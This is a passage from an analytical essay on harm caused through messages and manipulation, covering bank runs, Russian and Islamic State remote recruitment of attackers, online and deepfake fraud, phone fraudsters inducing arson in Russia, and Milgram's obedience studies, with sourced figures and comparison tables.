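If 20 people withdraw, the cash covers them. If 40 withdraw, the bank must also sell a third of its loans for $20,000, and the rest will bring in $60,000, exactly enough for the remaining 60 people. If more than 40 withdraw, somebody who waits will lose money. If all 100 withdraw, the bank can raise only $80,000, so the last 20 in the queue get nothing.

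A depositor should leave her money in the bank if she expects fewer than 40 withdrawals and hurry to withdraw it if she expects more. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. As with the forged letter about the small-town savings bank, she may know that the rumour is false and still be right to withdraw her money. A truthful denial therefore helps a bank less than it helped Emulex. Deposit insurance works better, because a depositor who will get her money back anyway has no reason to join the queue.

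### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, was much weaker than the bank in that example. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its unrecognised losses on these bonds were about as large as its capital. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured.

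On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Investors in start-ups advised their companies to withdraw their money, and the advice spread through emails, group chats and Twitter. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in 2008.

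*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), by J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues, tries to measure Twitter's part in the run by comparing banks according to how much people had tweeted about them before the crisis. Banks that had drawn more tweets lost more of their share value during the run, even after the researchers allowed for uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. The effect was strongest at banks that were already vulnerable. Hour by hour, heavier discussion of a bank also predicted further falls in its share price, and negative tweets from people in the start-up community had a particularly strong effect.

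This is good evidence that Twitter contributed to the run, but weaker evidence of how much. The study measures share prices, not withdrawals, and people tweet more about a bank when they have new reasons to worry. It also can't separate the effect of Twitter from that of the private messages investors sent at the same time. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors, but accepted that social media and online banking may have made runs faster. Silicon Valley Bank might well have failed without Twitter, though probably not within two days.

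Deliberate messages helped to start a bank run in Bulgaria in 2014. On 27 June, after anonymous emails and text messages had urged people to take out their money, customers of First Investment Bank withdrew 800 million leva (about €400 million). The warnings were believable because another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier. Police arrested several people. The European Commission approved a government credit line of 3.3 billion leva for Bulgaria's banks, and First Investment Bank opened as usual the following Monday.

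## Attackers recruited and directed online

The hoaxers who moved share prices only needed traders to believe them, but burning down a building in another country requires someone there to set the fire. Since 2022, Russian intelligence services have found attackers through messaging apps. Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, had done the same a few years earlier. In both campaigns, a *handler*, meaning a person who recruits and instructs someone else to act, stayed abroad and sent messages. Many of Russia's recruits were *disposable agents*, untrained people, usually paid and hired online, whose loss mattered little to the handler.

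### Why Russia turned to strangers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working in Europe under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the incidents it recorded before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Russia denies waging a covert campaign in Europe.

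*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a study by the British defence institute RUSI, compares the new system to the gig economy. Recruiters look for people on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels and encrypted private chats, and on other social media and gaming platforms. Some of the investigators RUSI consulted had posed as recruits. The recruiters asked them only for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and offered a list of tasks to choose from.

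The expulsions explain the timing well. But hiring strangers is also cheap and easy to deny, so Russia might have started doing it anyway.

### The London warehouse fire

Dylan Earl was 20 and lived with his parents in Leicestershire, where he worked for his father and sold cocaine. In June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel run by supporters of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that the Russian state was then taking under direct control. He soon began exchanging messages with accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe what followed. Wagner recruited openly, and in 2023 and 2024 a channel with more than 500,000 subscribers published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

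The target was two warehouses in east London, whose occupants sent parcels, humanitarian aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver, whom the jury later acquitted. They bought petrol on the way. Shortly after 11.30 that night Rose poured it around the building and lit it, while Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl.

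Only Earl knew that the order came from Wagner. The handlers needed to persuade just one person. The rest of the team came together within hours, mostly through people who already knew one another.

A lorry driver parked beside the warehouse tried to put the fire out, and people in nearby flats had to leave. Sixty firefighters attended, and nobody was hurt. The judge put the damage at about £1.3 million, while the CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, put it at around £1 million.

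Earl's handlers thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. He told a psychiatrist that he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency. The damage, by the judge's figure, was about 300 times that payment, although this ratio leaves out the handlers' time and their failed recruitment attempts. The effect of the order is clearer than in most of the earlier cases, because none of these men had a grievance against the warehouse, and without the order it would almost certainly not have burned that night. However, Wagner might have found someone else. Ten days later an arsonist set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same companies.

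Earl next planned a more ambitious job: attacks on a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, central London, and the kidnapping of their owner, Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who had criticised President Putin. He commissioned a video of both premises and asked one contact to introduce him to the IRA. Privet Bot now insisted on approving the time and place of any fire in advance.

Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. In October 2025 the judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison, and the five others to between seven and 12 years each. One of the five was a drug contact who knew about the plans and did not report them. The judge said that no Russian national had been "exposed to discovery or capture".

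### Who takes the work

The fullest public count of such people comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think-tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and nearly all of those who sympathised with the Kremlin wanted payment too.

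Recruits often began with a small task for very little money, then took on riskier and better-paid ones. This lets a handler find out cheaply who is reliable, and each task makes it harder for the recruit to go to the police. About 90 per cent of recruits acted with at least one other person.

The recruits had little else in common. Eleven were under 18, and 44 had criminal records. The largest group was people from former Soviet states who had settled in Europe, many of them Ukrainian refugees in debt or out of work. About half of the perpetrators did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there for the job, usually for a few hundred euros, and left immediately afterwards.

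Motives are harder to establish than ages or criminal records. ICCT counts Earl among 26 "believers" who acted partly out of conviction. The judge, however, thought his pro-Russian remarks might have been role play and found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She had read his messages and several expert reports on him, so her view probably deserves more weight than ICCT's.

The data also come mostly from people the authorities identified. Careful saboteurs are less likely to be identified, so the true share of amateurs may be lower than the dataset suggests.

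### What it pays

RUSI reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder. Offers to Ukrainians are often about a tenth of those made to recruits in Western Europe. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord* (2026) gives a usual range of $1,500 to $3,000 for spying and sabotage, citing Ukrainian military intelligence. Recruits often receive less than they were offered.

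| Task | Offered | Paid, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti (RUSI) | A few dollars | – |
| Video of vandalism against a British mosque (ICCT) | £100 | – |
| Installing a camera (RUSI) | $400 | – |
| Reconnaissance in Poland by a Canadian teenager (RUSI) | – | About $600 in bitcoin |
| Burning a British police vehicle (ICCT) | £2,500 | – |
| Arson at an IKEA shop in Vilnius (RUSI) | €10,000 | A used car |
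| Setting fire to the London warehouse (Central Criminal Court) | £20,000, according to Mensah | No evidence that he received anything |
| Murder (RUSI) | Up to $10,000 | – |

Recruiters save money when they don't pay recruits what they promised, and the recruits can't sue to be paid for arson, but cheating them also makes them unreliable. Reeves said he discussed the Mayfair attacks only to string Earl along because he had not been paid for the first fire, and the judge accepted that Reeves may have hoped to trick Earl into paying him.

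Handlers sometimes use lies to recruit attackers. After one arson attempt failed, they posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house, according to ICCT. Telephone fraudsters have talked their own victims into committing arson for no payment.

Payment also leaves evidence. The Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn his bitcoin into cash. In another case, three saboteurs were paid about $1,000 each, and analysts traced the payments to a single broker's wallet. If police had known about that wallet early enough, they might have identified new recruits as the money reached them, but police usually learn of a wallet only after an arrest.

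### Why the counts differ

RUSI reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted two incidents of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. ICCT's total of 151 incidents covers four years and includes vandalism and posters as well as fires and bombs. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT lists only 15 incidents in Germany for all four years, because investigators rarely identify the perpetrators.

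European countries have no common legal definition of sabotage, and RUSI finds that states on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia faster and more openly than many in Western Europe. Poland may therefore lead ICCT's list, with 31 incidents, partly because its officials blame Russia more readily. Poland is also the main route for aid to Ukraine, which makes it an obvious target.

Counts for recent periods also keep rising as more incidents are discovered. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025 and came to light only later, often when an investigation ended. A fall in the newest figures can therefore occur simply because some incidents have not yet come to light.

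Estimates of the trend also vary by source. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) that covers the 12 months to September 2026. Dragonfly found a rise of 62 per cent, but it counts a broader set of "hybrid" attacks, which includes espionage. Both groups of analysts agree that the campaign is growing, but neither figure measures how much damage it does.

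### Islamic State's online planners

Islamic State asked far more of its recruits, who were expected to kill people and would probably die or go to prison for life. Its planners offered them religious reward and recognition, but usually no money.

HSToday describes a "virtually planned" attack as one in which Islamic State members guide the attacker through sustained online contact, and the attacker has no physical connection with the group, such as having trained in Syria. These members might choose the target, explain how to make a bomb or simply encourage a hesitant recruit.

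*Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) compiles the main counts of plots in which online contact with planners played a part: eight of 38 in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, and at least 16 of 38 in Europe between January 2014 and October 2016. The European count comes from *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (2016), by Petter Nesser and colleagues. They found 19 plots with online instruction, but three involved people who had already fought abroad, which would explain the lower figure of 16.

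Like Russia, Islamic State turned to remote recruits largely because sending its own people had become difficult. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* attributes the change to military pressure, police work and tighter security on the Turkish border, which made it harder for the group to send trained fighters home to attack.

### Whether remote plots fail more often

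Dass found that 89 per cent of 57 plots that Islamic State directed online between 2014 and 2020 failed. But most terrorist plots fail. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* found that the authorities completely or partly foiled 82 per cent of American jihadist plots of all kinds. The two studies define failure differently, so the gap of seven percentage points is little evidence that online direction makes plots more likely to fail.

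The gap looks much wider in Europe. Hegghammer (2016), in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, reports that attackers carried out about half of the serious jihadist plots there in 2015 and 2016. This is still a rough comparison, because Dass's plots cover a longer period and were not all in Europe. But *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* directly compares remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States with those by returning fighters, and also finds that the remotely planned attacks succeeded less often.

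Hegghammer counts 273 people killed by jihadists in Europe from 2014 to 2016. Cells that Islamic State had trained and sent killed 162 of them, 130 in Paris in November 2015 and 32 in Brussels the following March. A man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice killed another 86, and no evidence has emerged that anyone abroad instructed him. Remotely guided attackers can therefore have caused at most the remaining 25 deaths, about one in eleven, even though planners were involved in more than 40 per cent of the plots.

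Distance may not be the only reason. Before the borders closed, the most determined and capable supporters could travel to Syria for training, and the planners had to work with many of those who stayed behind. Some of these recruits would probably have failed even with in-person instruction.

Distance made it hard for planners to know whom they were dealing with. In December 2015 a planner in Syria encouraged Emanuel Lutchman, a mentally ill man with no money, to attack a New Year's Eve gathering in Rochester, New York. The three accomplices Lutchman found were all working for the FBI, and they gave him the $40 he needed for a machete and other supplies. The same planner later put another American recruit in touch with an FBI informant he believed was a supporter. A handler who can check people only through messages has much the same problem as Sir William Waterlow, who checked Reis's story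 through Reis's own partners.

American-led air strikes and other operations killed most of Islamic State's important planners between 2015 and 2017, and Dass notes that the number of plots fell sharply after 2016. The group was also losing territory and appeal at the time, so the killings may not fully explain the decline. Russian handlers have the protection of a nuclear-armed state, so their enemies cannot kill them in this way.

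### When remote guidance nearly worked

Most successful remotely guided attacks used knives or vehicles, because untrained people find it difficult to make a bomb. In 2017 Islamic State tried to solve this problem by mailing partly assembled bomb components from Turkey to two brothers in Sydney, who planned to destroy an airliner. *Operation Silves*, an account of the investigation, reports that the plot went undetected for more than six months, until a foreign intelligence service warned Australia on 26 July. Police made arrests three days later.

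By then the plotters had already taken a bomb to the airport and given up. They may have done so because their luggage exceeded the airline's weight limit, but accounts differ. Australian police were confident that airport screening would have found the device. Still, this was a worse near miss than most, because neither surveillance nor the plotters' inexperience had stopped them before they reached the check-in desk.

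The March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow, which killed more than 130 people, may be the deadliest case of remote recruitment. One of the four gunmen said in an interrogation video that a preacher had approached him on Telegram and offered him money. The video is poor evidence, because he was speaking as a prisoner and the suspects appeared in court with visible injuries. Dass points out that the gunmen had links to a wider network in Dagestan, where Russian raids uncovered weapons and explosives. Even if the gunmen were recruited online, people on the ground probably helped make the attack possible.

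### Bungled jobs and small damage

Nobody has published a failure rate for Russian sabotage comparable to Dass's figure. Setting fire to a building at night is easier than killing people in a crowd, so the rate may well be lower. Still, many attempts have failed. In September 2024 a network working for Russian military intelligence twice tried to burn a Lithuanian factory's military equipment intended for Ukraine. The second pair of men had come from Spain, and they could not get the equipment to catch fire. An attack on Leipzig airport in August 2026 also failed (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). Polish authorities have stopped many arson plots before anyone started a fire.

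Most of the successful attacks have done little damage compared with the war they are meant to influence. The £1.3 million loss from the London fire was serious for two small companies but tiny compared with British spending on aid to Ukraine. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), a summary of the IISS study, reports more arson and explosive devices but finds that the campaign has not stopped European aid.

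A few incidents were much larger than average. Arsonists working for Russia burned down Marywilska 44, a large shopping centre in Warsaw, in May 2024. That summer, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL courier depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. They went off on the ground, but if one had ignited in flight, it could have brought down an aircraft. Cargo companies and aviation authorities had to tighten their procedures afterwards, so the total cost was greater than the fire damage.

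RUSI's experts argue that even failed attacks serve Russia, because they frighten people, occupy the police and reveal how the authorities respond. This is plausible, but if failures and successes both count in Russia's favour, no evidence could show that the campaign was going badly. A better test would be whether the campaign has reduced support for Ukraine, and so far there is little sign that it has.

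### Back to professionals

Russia seems to have found that disposable agents were inadequate for its more serious plans. In May 2026 Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported that Russian services relied mainly on one-time recruits from the internet in 2023, but in 2024 and 2025 put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" drawn from organised crime. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*, the services now prefer former soldiers, police officers and Wagner mercenaries, and train more of their agents in Russia. The ABW opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years, and 62 people have been arrested.

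In November 2025, attackers came from Belarus into Poland, blew up a section of the Warsaw–Lublin railway used for deliveries to Ukraine, and went straight back. One of them had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time and taken part in an earlier, failed bombing of a Ukrainian factory. A train narrowly missed the broken track, and nobody was hurt.

This is a change of emphasis, since UNN's report shows that Russia was still looking for recruits on Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord in November 2026. Professionals are more likely to handle explosives competently and keep quiet, and the ABW warns that Russia now accepts that people may die. But they cost more than teenagers recruited to set fires. Training them in person also puts handlers at more risk, because an agent who is caught can describe the people who taught him, while Earl knew his employers only by two online names.

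## Telephone and online fraud, and victims talked into arson

Dylan Earl and the men who burned the London warehouse knew they were committing a crime. Many fraudsters instead use victims who think what they are doing is legitimate. Usually the victims make a payment, but since 2022 telephone fraudsters have also persuaded Russians to attack army recruitment offices, banks and police cars.

### What victims report losing

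The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, records losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before. Fraud accounted for about 85 per cent of these losses. The main types of fraud took large sums from each victim.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
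| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| False technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | $0.9 billion | $40,100 |
| Impersonating the government | 32,424 | $0.8 billion | $24,600 |
| Any type that mentions AI | 22,364 | $0.9 billion | $39,900 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates the email account of someone a business trusts, such as a director or supplier, and asks for a payment. Staff then send the money through the business's normal payment process.

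The person who receives the money may be a victim too. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million for a property to an account named in a fraudulent email. The account's owner had fallen for a different fraud, and the fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. By then the account's bank knew about it and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the payment.

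Quick action like this often works. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze 58 per cent of the money. But these cases made up only a small part of the year's losses, partly because many victims do not realise in time that they are being defrauded. When FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment frauds, 78 per cent did not know they were being defrauded.

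The true losses are larger, because many victims never report them. The Consumer Federation of America estimates them at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-related fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. A company that loses a million dollars is probably more likely to report it than a pensioner who loses a few hundred, so a single multiplier could make the total badly wrong.

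The AI figure is also uncertain because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI at all. This leaves out victims who never noticed that a voice or message was artificial, but could include someone who put money into a fake AI trading program. By this count, AI featured in about 4 per cent of all losses and 1 per cent of losses from business email compromise. The FBI published such a figure for the first time in this report (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*), so it cannot yet show a trend.

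### The workers in the scam compounds

Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The fraudster makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, then spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site that displays growing profits, and discovers the fraud only when trying to withdraw them. Unlike Albania's pyramid funds, the site doesn't need to pay anyone, because victims believe the profits they see on the screen.

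These conversations take a great deal of labour. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these frauds and force trafficked people to do the work. Many had answered advertisements for ordinary office jobs but were held in guarded compounds, where managers beat those who missed their targets. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were forced to work in online scams.

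The fraud harms its victims through messages alone, but the organisers also use walls and guards to hold the workers who send them. The organisers therefore do not fit the definition of an information-only actor, even though an individual worker contributes only information.

Dividing $7.2 billion by 220,000 workers gives about $33,000 per worker. This figure is very rough because the compounds also rob people in other countries and many victims never report their losses. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about $6.3 billion in under four hours, after almost five months of preparation. Fraud by conversation brings in large sums mainly because so many people work at it. According to the FBI, scammers now use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

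### The false meeting at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message saying the firm had to carry out a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

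Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an artificial imitation of a real person. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had made the deepfakes from video and audio they found on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The fraudsters had recorded the meeting beforehand, so the figures on the screen could give instructions but not answer questions. China Daily (2024) reports that they then ended the call on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message.

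Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Police had made no arrests by early February. Arup said that the fraudsters had not broken into its systems and that its finances were unaffected.

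The fraudsters needed a convincing recording, some research into the firm and people to open or control the five accounts. Nobody has published what this cost, but it was surely a tiny fraction of what they took. They used AI only to overcome the employee's initial doubt. Otherwise they relied on secrecy, as Reis did in 1925 when he used forged letters to keep a London printer from checking with the Bank of Portugal. Calling head office on a number the employee already had would probably have ended the fraud on the first day.

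Deepfake video scams were also rarer than Arup's loss suggests. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports three cases from 2023 to mid-2024, including Arup's and another that cost a company only HK$4 million. Arup lost $25.6 million, nearly as much as the $30 million that all American victims of AI-related business email compromise reported losing in 2025.

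### Russians persuaded to commit arson

On 1 August 2023 Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old pensioner, started a fire at the door of an army recruitment office in St Petersburg. Callers posing as security officials had already persuaded her to borrow 200,000 roubles (about $2,000) and transfer it to a "safe" account. They told her the fire would help catch the thieves, and she went home expecting the security services to thank her. A military court later sentenced her to ten years in prison.

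The independent Russian news outlet Mediazona counted 187 such attacks by the end of 2024. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) compares them with attacks by opponents of the war in Ukraine.

| Year | Attacks organised by telephone fraudsters | Anti-war attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

The total evidently leaves out at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the presidential election of March 2024. In most of those, people poured dye into ballot boxes, lit fires or set off fireworks.

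Mediazona also read 45 published verdicts on people whom fraudsters had persuaded to attack recruitment offices, banks and other targets. Twenty-four include detailed testimony, and the stories are similar. The callers claimed to be bank employees, police or officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and often sent forged documents. They said that thieves were after the victim's savings and offered to help protect the money. Once it was gone, they asked the victim to start a fire as part of a secret operation. They said the fire would be a signal or cause a panic, and the authorities would then arrest the thieves and return the money.

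The fraudsters told victims to keep the operation secret, often from their families, and called them constantly. An 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to them 155 times in nine days. By the time relatives or colleagues noticed, it was often too late to convince the victim. A cleaner in the Far East pushed past her son when he tried to stop her, because she believed she was on an FSB assignment. In Vladimir, a clerk's boss told her that fraudsters had deceived her, and she replied that they really were FSB officers.

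None of the people convicted had clearly opposed the war, and character references described several as patriots who supported the president. The callers gave loyal people false information about who was calling and who was inside the building, so they did not have to change anyone's loyalties. This is probably much easier than turning a supporter of the war into a saboteur, which helps explain how the callers could succeed in only days or weeks. The people who prepared the Rwandan genocide spent far longer encouraging hatred.

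Not everyone believed the story. When Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, refused to act, the supposed officer threatened his family. An 18-year-old physics student killed himself in Moscow just before the end of 2024. His mother said he had been answering calls from strangers all day and had refused to carry out a terrorist attack for them.

Nobody has caught the callers, and judges mostly treated the arsonists as deliberate criminals. In 23 of the 45 verdicts, they held that defendants had colluded with the people who had robbed them. Of the 56 cases in which Mediazona knew the outcome, 30 ended in suspended sentences and 13 in prison terms of up to 13 years.

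### Who directs the callers

The FSB says most of the callers work from Ukraine. Russian prosecutors have accused organisations linked to the Ukrainian government of financing them, and a senior manager at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said the callers gave about 40 per cent of the stolen money to Ukraine's armed forces. Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* (2024) reported no reaction from Kyiv to the accusations in December.

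Fraudulent call centres operated in Ukraine before the war. Researchers at the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime found that some later advertised for staff by appealing to hatred of Russia. But they also found that the owners moved the money abroad or into cryptocurrency, which looks more like ordinary crime than a contribution to the war. Mediazona could not establish who had decided to ask victims to commit arson.

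At least 37 of the attacks took place between 29 July and 3 August 2023, and 65 between 13 and 27 December 2024, so two periods totalling 21 days account for more than half of the three-year total. Fraudsters rob Russians by telephone all year round, so these waves probably began because many callers started asking for arson at once, not because more people had suddenly become easy to deceive. That suggests some coordination, but not necessarily by a government. A large criminal network could have changed its script, or several call centres could have copied one another.

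Mediazona's count stops at the end of 2024, and the later evidence is patchier. Martovalieva (2026), writing in July for the Russian state broadcaster RT, described incidents caused by fraudsters as almost daily and increasingly involving teenagers, but RT has reasons to emphasise a threat it blames on Ukraine. The scheme has also appeared in Ukraine, where *It starts with an ordinary call* (2026), from the broadcaster TSN, warns that callers threaten people with prison and urge some of them to commit terrorist attacks.

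### Small fires and unanswered calls

Most of the attacks did little damage. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023), which covers at least 16 early cases, reports that almost all attempts to start a fire failed. In one of the more serious attacks of December 2024, an explosion damaged cash machines and broke windows at a St Petersburg bank but injured no one, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions*. In others, fireworks forced people to leave shopping centres and a post office. The arsonists had no training, and police often caught them on the spot.

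Earl's Russian handlers had to pay for the London fire, though, whereas the telephone fraudsters usually made a profit by robbing their arsonists first. A 77-year-old woman in Kaluga transferred 800,000 roubles (about $8,000) before she attacked a recruitment office. That profit makes leverage hard to calculate, but it can make the method worth repeating even if each fire achieves almost nothing.

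The callers also spent time on their victims. *St Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports "hundreds of calls" to one woman in the month before her attempt. Nobody has counted how many people the callers asked to commit arson, and nobody knows how much time they spent on people who did not do it. Mediazona notes that most victims break off contact once they have lost their money, and people who hang up at the first request for arson do not appear in court records.

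Figures for telephone fraud in general give some idea of the scale. According to www1.ru's *Scammers are back in touch* (2026), the Russian operator MTS reported that fraudsters attempted more than 30 million calls in the 12 days to 11 January 2026, including more than 2,500 to one person in Tomsk. MTS was promoting its call-blocking service, so it had a reason to report a high number. The Bank of Russia recorded 460,130 completed frauds in the third quarter of 2025 and about 28.5 million that banks prevented, so roughly one in 63 succeeded. But the bank counts money transfers, not calls, and includes frauds that involved no conversation.

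It is also unclear whether Russia is getting the problem under control. President Putin claimed at the end of 2025 that losses from telephone fraud had fallen by 33 per cent (Kolomychenko 2026, Carnegie Endowment). But the central bank's third-quarter figures, which cover a wider range of fraud, show slightly higher losses than the average of the previous four quarters.

### Obedience to a voice

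Americans had obeyed similar calls long before. From the early 1990s until 2004, a caller posing as a policeman phoned restaurants and shops, said that an employee was a thief, and told the manager to strip-search her. Reporters later counted about 70 cases in some 30 states, but the number of managers who hung up is unknown.

The best-documented call came to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. For more than three hours, an assistant manager and others followed the caller's orders against an 18-year-old employee. The assistant manager asked her fiancé to guard the employee, and he sexually assaulted the young woman on the caller's instructions. He later went to prison. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then telephoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that her boss had been asleep.

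Police charged a Florida man, but a jury acquitted him in 2006. The calls had stopped after his arrest, which suggests but does not prove that police had the right man. In a civil case, another jury found that McDonald's had failed to protect the employee even though it knew of earlier calls. The same trick had worked for about a decade because most managers were hearing it for the first time.

Many people explain such cases by citing the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest setting, 450 volts.

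That result is a poor guide to what a caller can achieve, because the experimenter was in the room. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the maximum shock, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. When two other apparent volunteers refused to go on, only four of 40 continued to the maximum. Both results fit the methods of the Russian callers, who called victims constantly and tried to keep them away from anyone who might object.

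Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue. She and her colleagues reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Milgram's headline figure therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. But obedience was still common decades later. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's.

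The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher also dispute that the volunteers were simply obeying, and argue that they continued because they thought they were helping a worthwhile scientific project. In Burger's study, nobody continued after the experimenter told them they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher's explanation fits the Russian arsonists better than blind obedience does, since most of them thought they were helping to catch criminals. It does not fit every case, because the callers also used threats, and some victims mainly wanted their money back.

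Perry's doubts do not apply to the Russian and American calls, in which people lost their savings, their freedom or their jobs. But Milgram recorded how many of his volunteers refused. Without the same figure for the calls, nobody can say whether the callers exploited a common human weakness or found a few unusually vulnerable people.

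## What the cases share, and how often such attempts fail

The people who harmed others with messages, forged papers, code or orders differed widely in the effort and resources they put in and in the share of the harm they caused. In the fifth column of the table, "nearly all" means that without the actor, the harm would very probably not have happened when it did.

| Case | What the actor put in | Who or what carried it out | Harm | How much was the actor's doing | What ended it |
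|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese banknotes, 1925 | Forged papers, £1,500 for the first printing, over a year's work by a few people | A printer, diplomats, currency dealers | £1.1 million, before recoveries | Nearly all the loss; a doubtful share of the later coup | A teller's suspicion and matching serial numbers |
| Albanian pyramid schemes, 1996–97 | Promises, advertising, little starting money | Savers, politicians, newspapers | At least $1.2 billion owed; about 2,000 deaths | Most of the lost savings; the deaths only in part | New deposits ran out |
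| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | A prophecy, repeated for 13 months | A king, chiefs, believers | About 40,000 deaths | Most of the destruction of food, but not all of the famine | Believers had nothing left to kill |
| Jonestown, 1978 | Two decades of preaching; armed guards | Followers and guards | 918 deaths | Nearly all, partly by force | The leader died too |
| Shakahola, to 2023 | Two decades of preaching; a ranch; violent assistants | Parents and assistants | About 480 to 530 deaths | Nearly all, partly by force | A tip to the police |
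| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | More than 20 years of teaching | Followers | 39 deaths | Nearly all | The group's own deaths |
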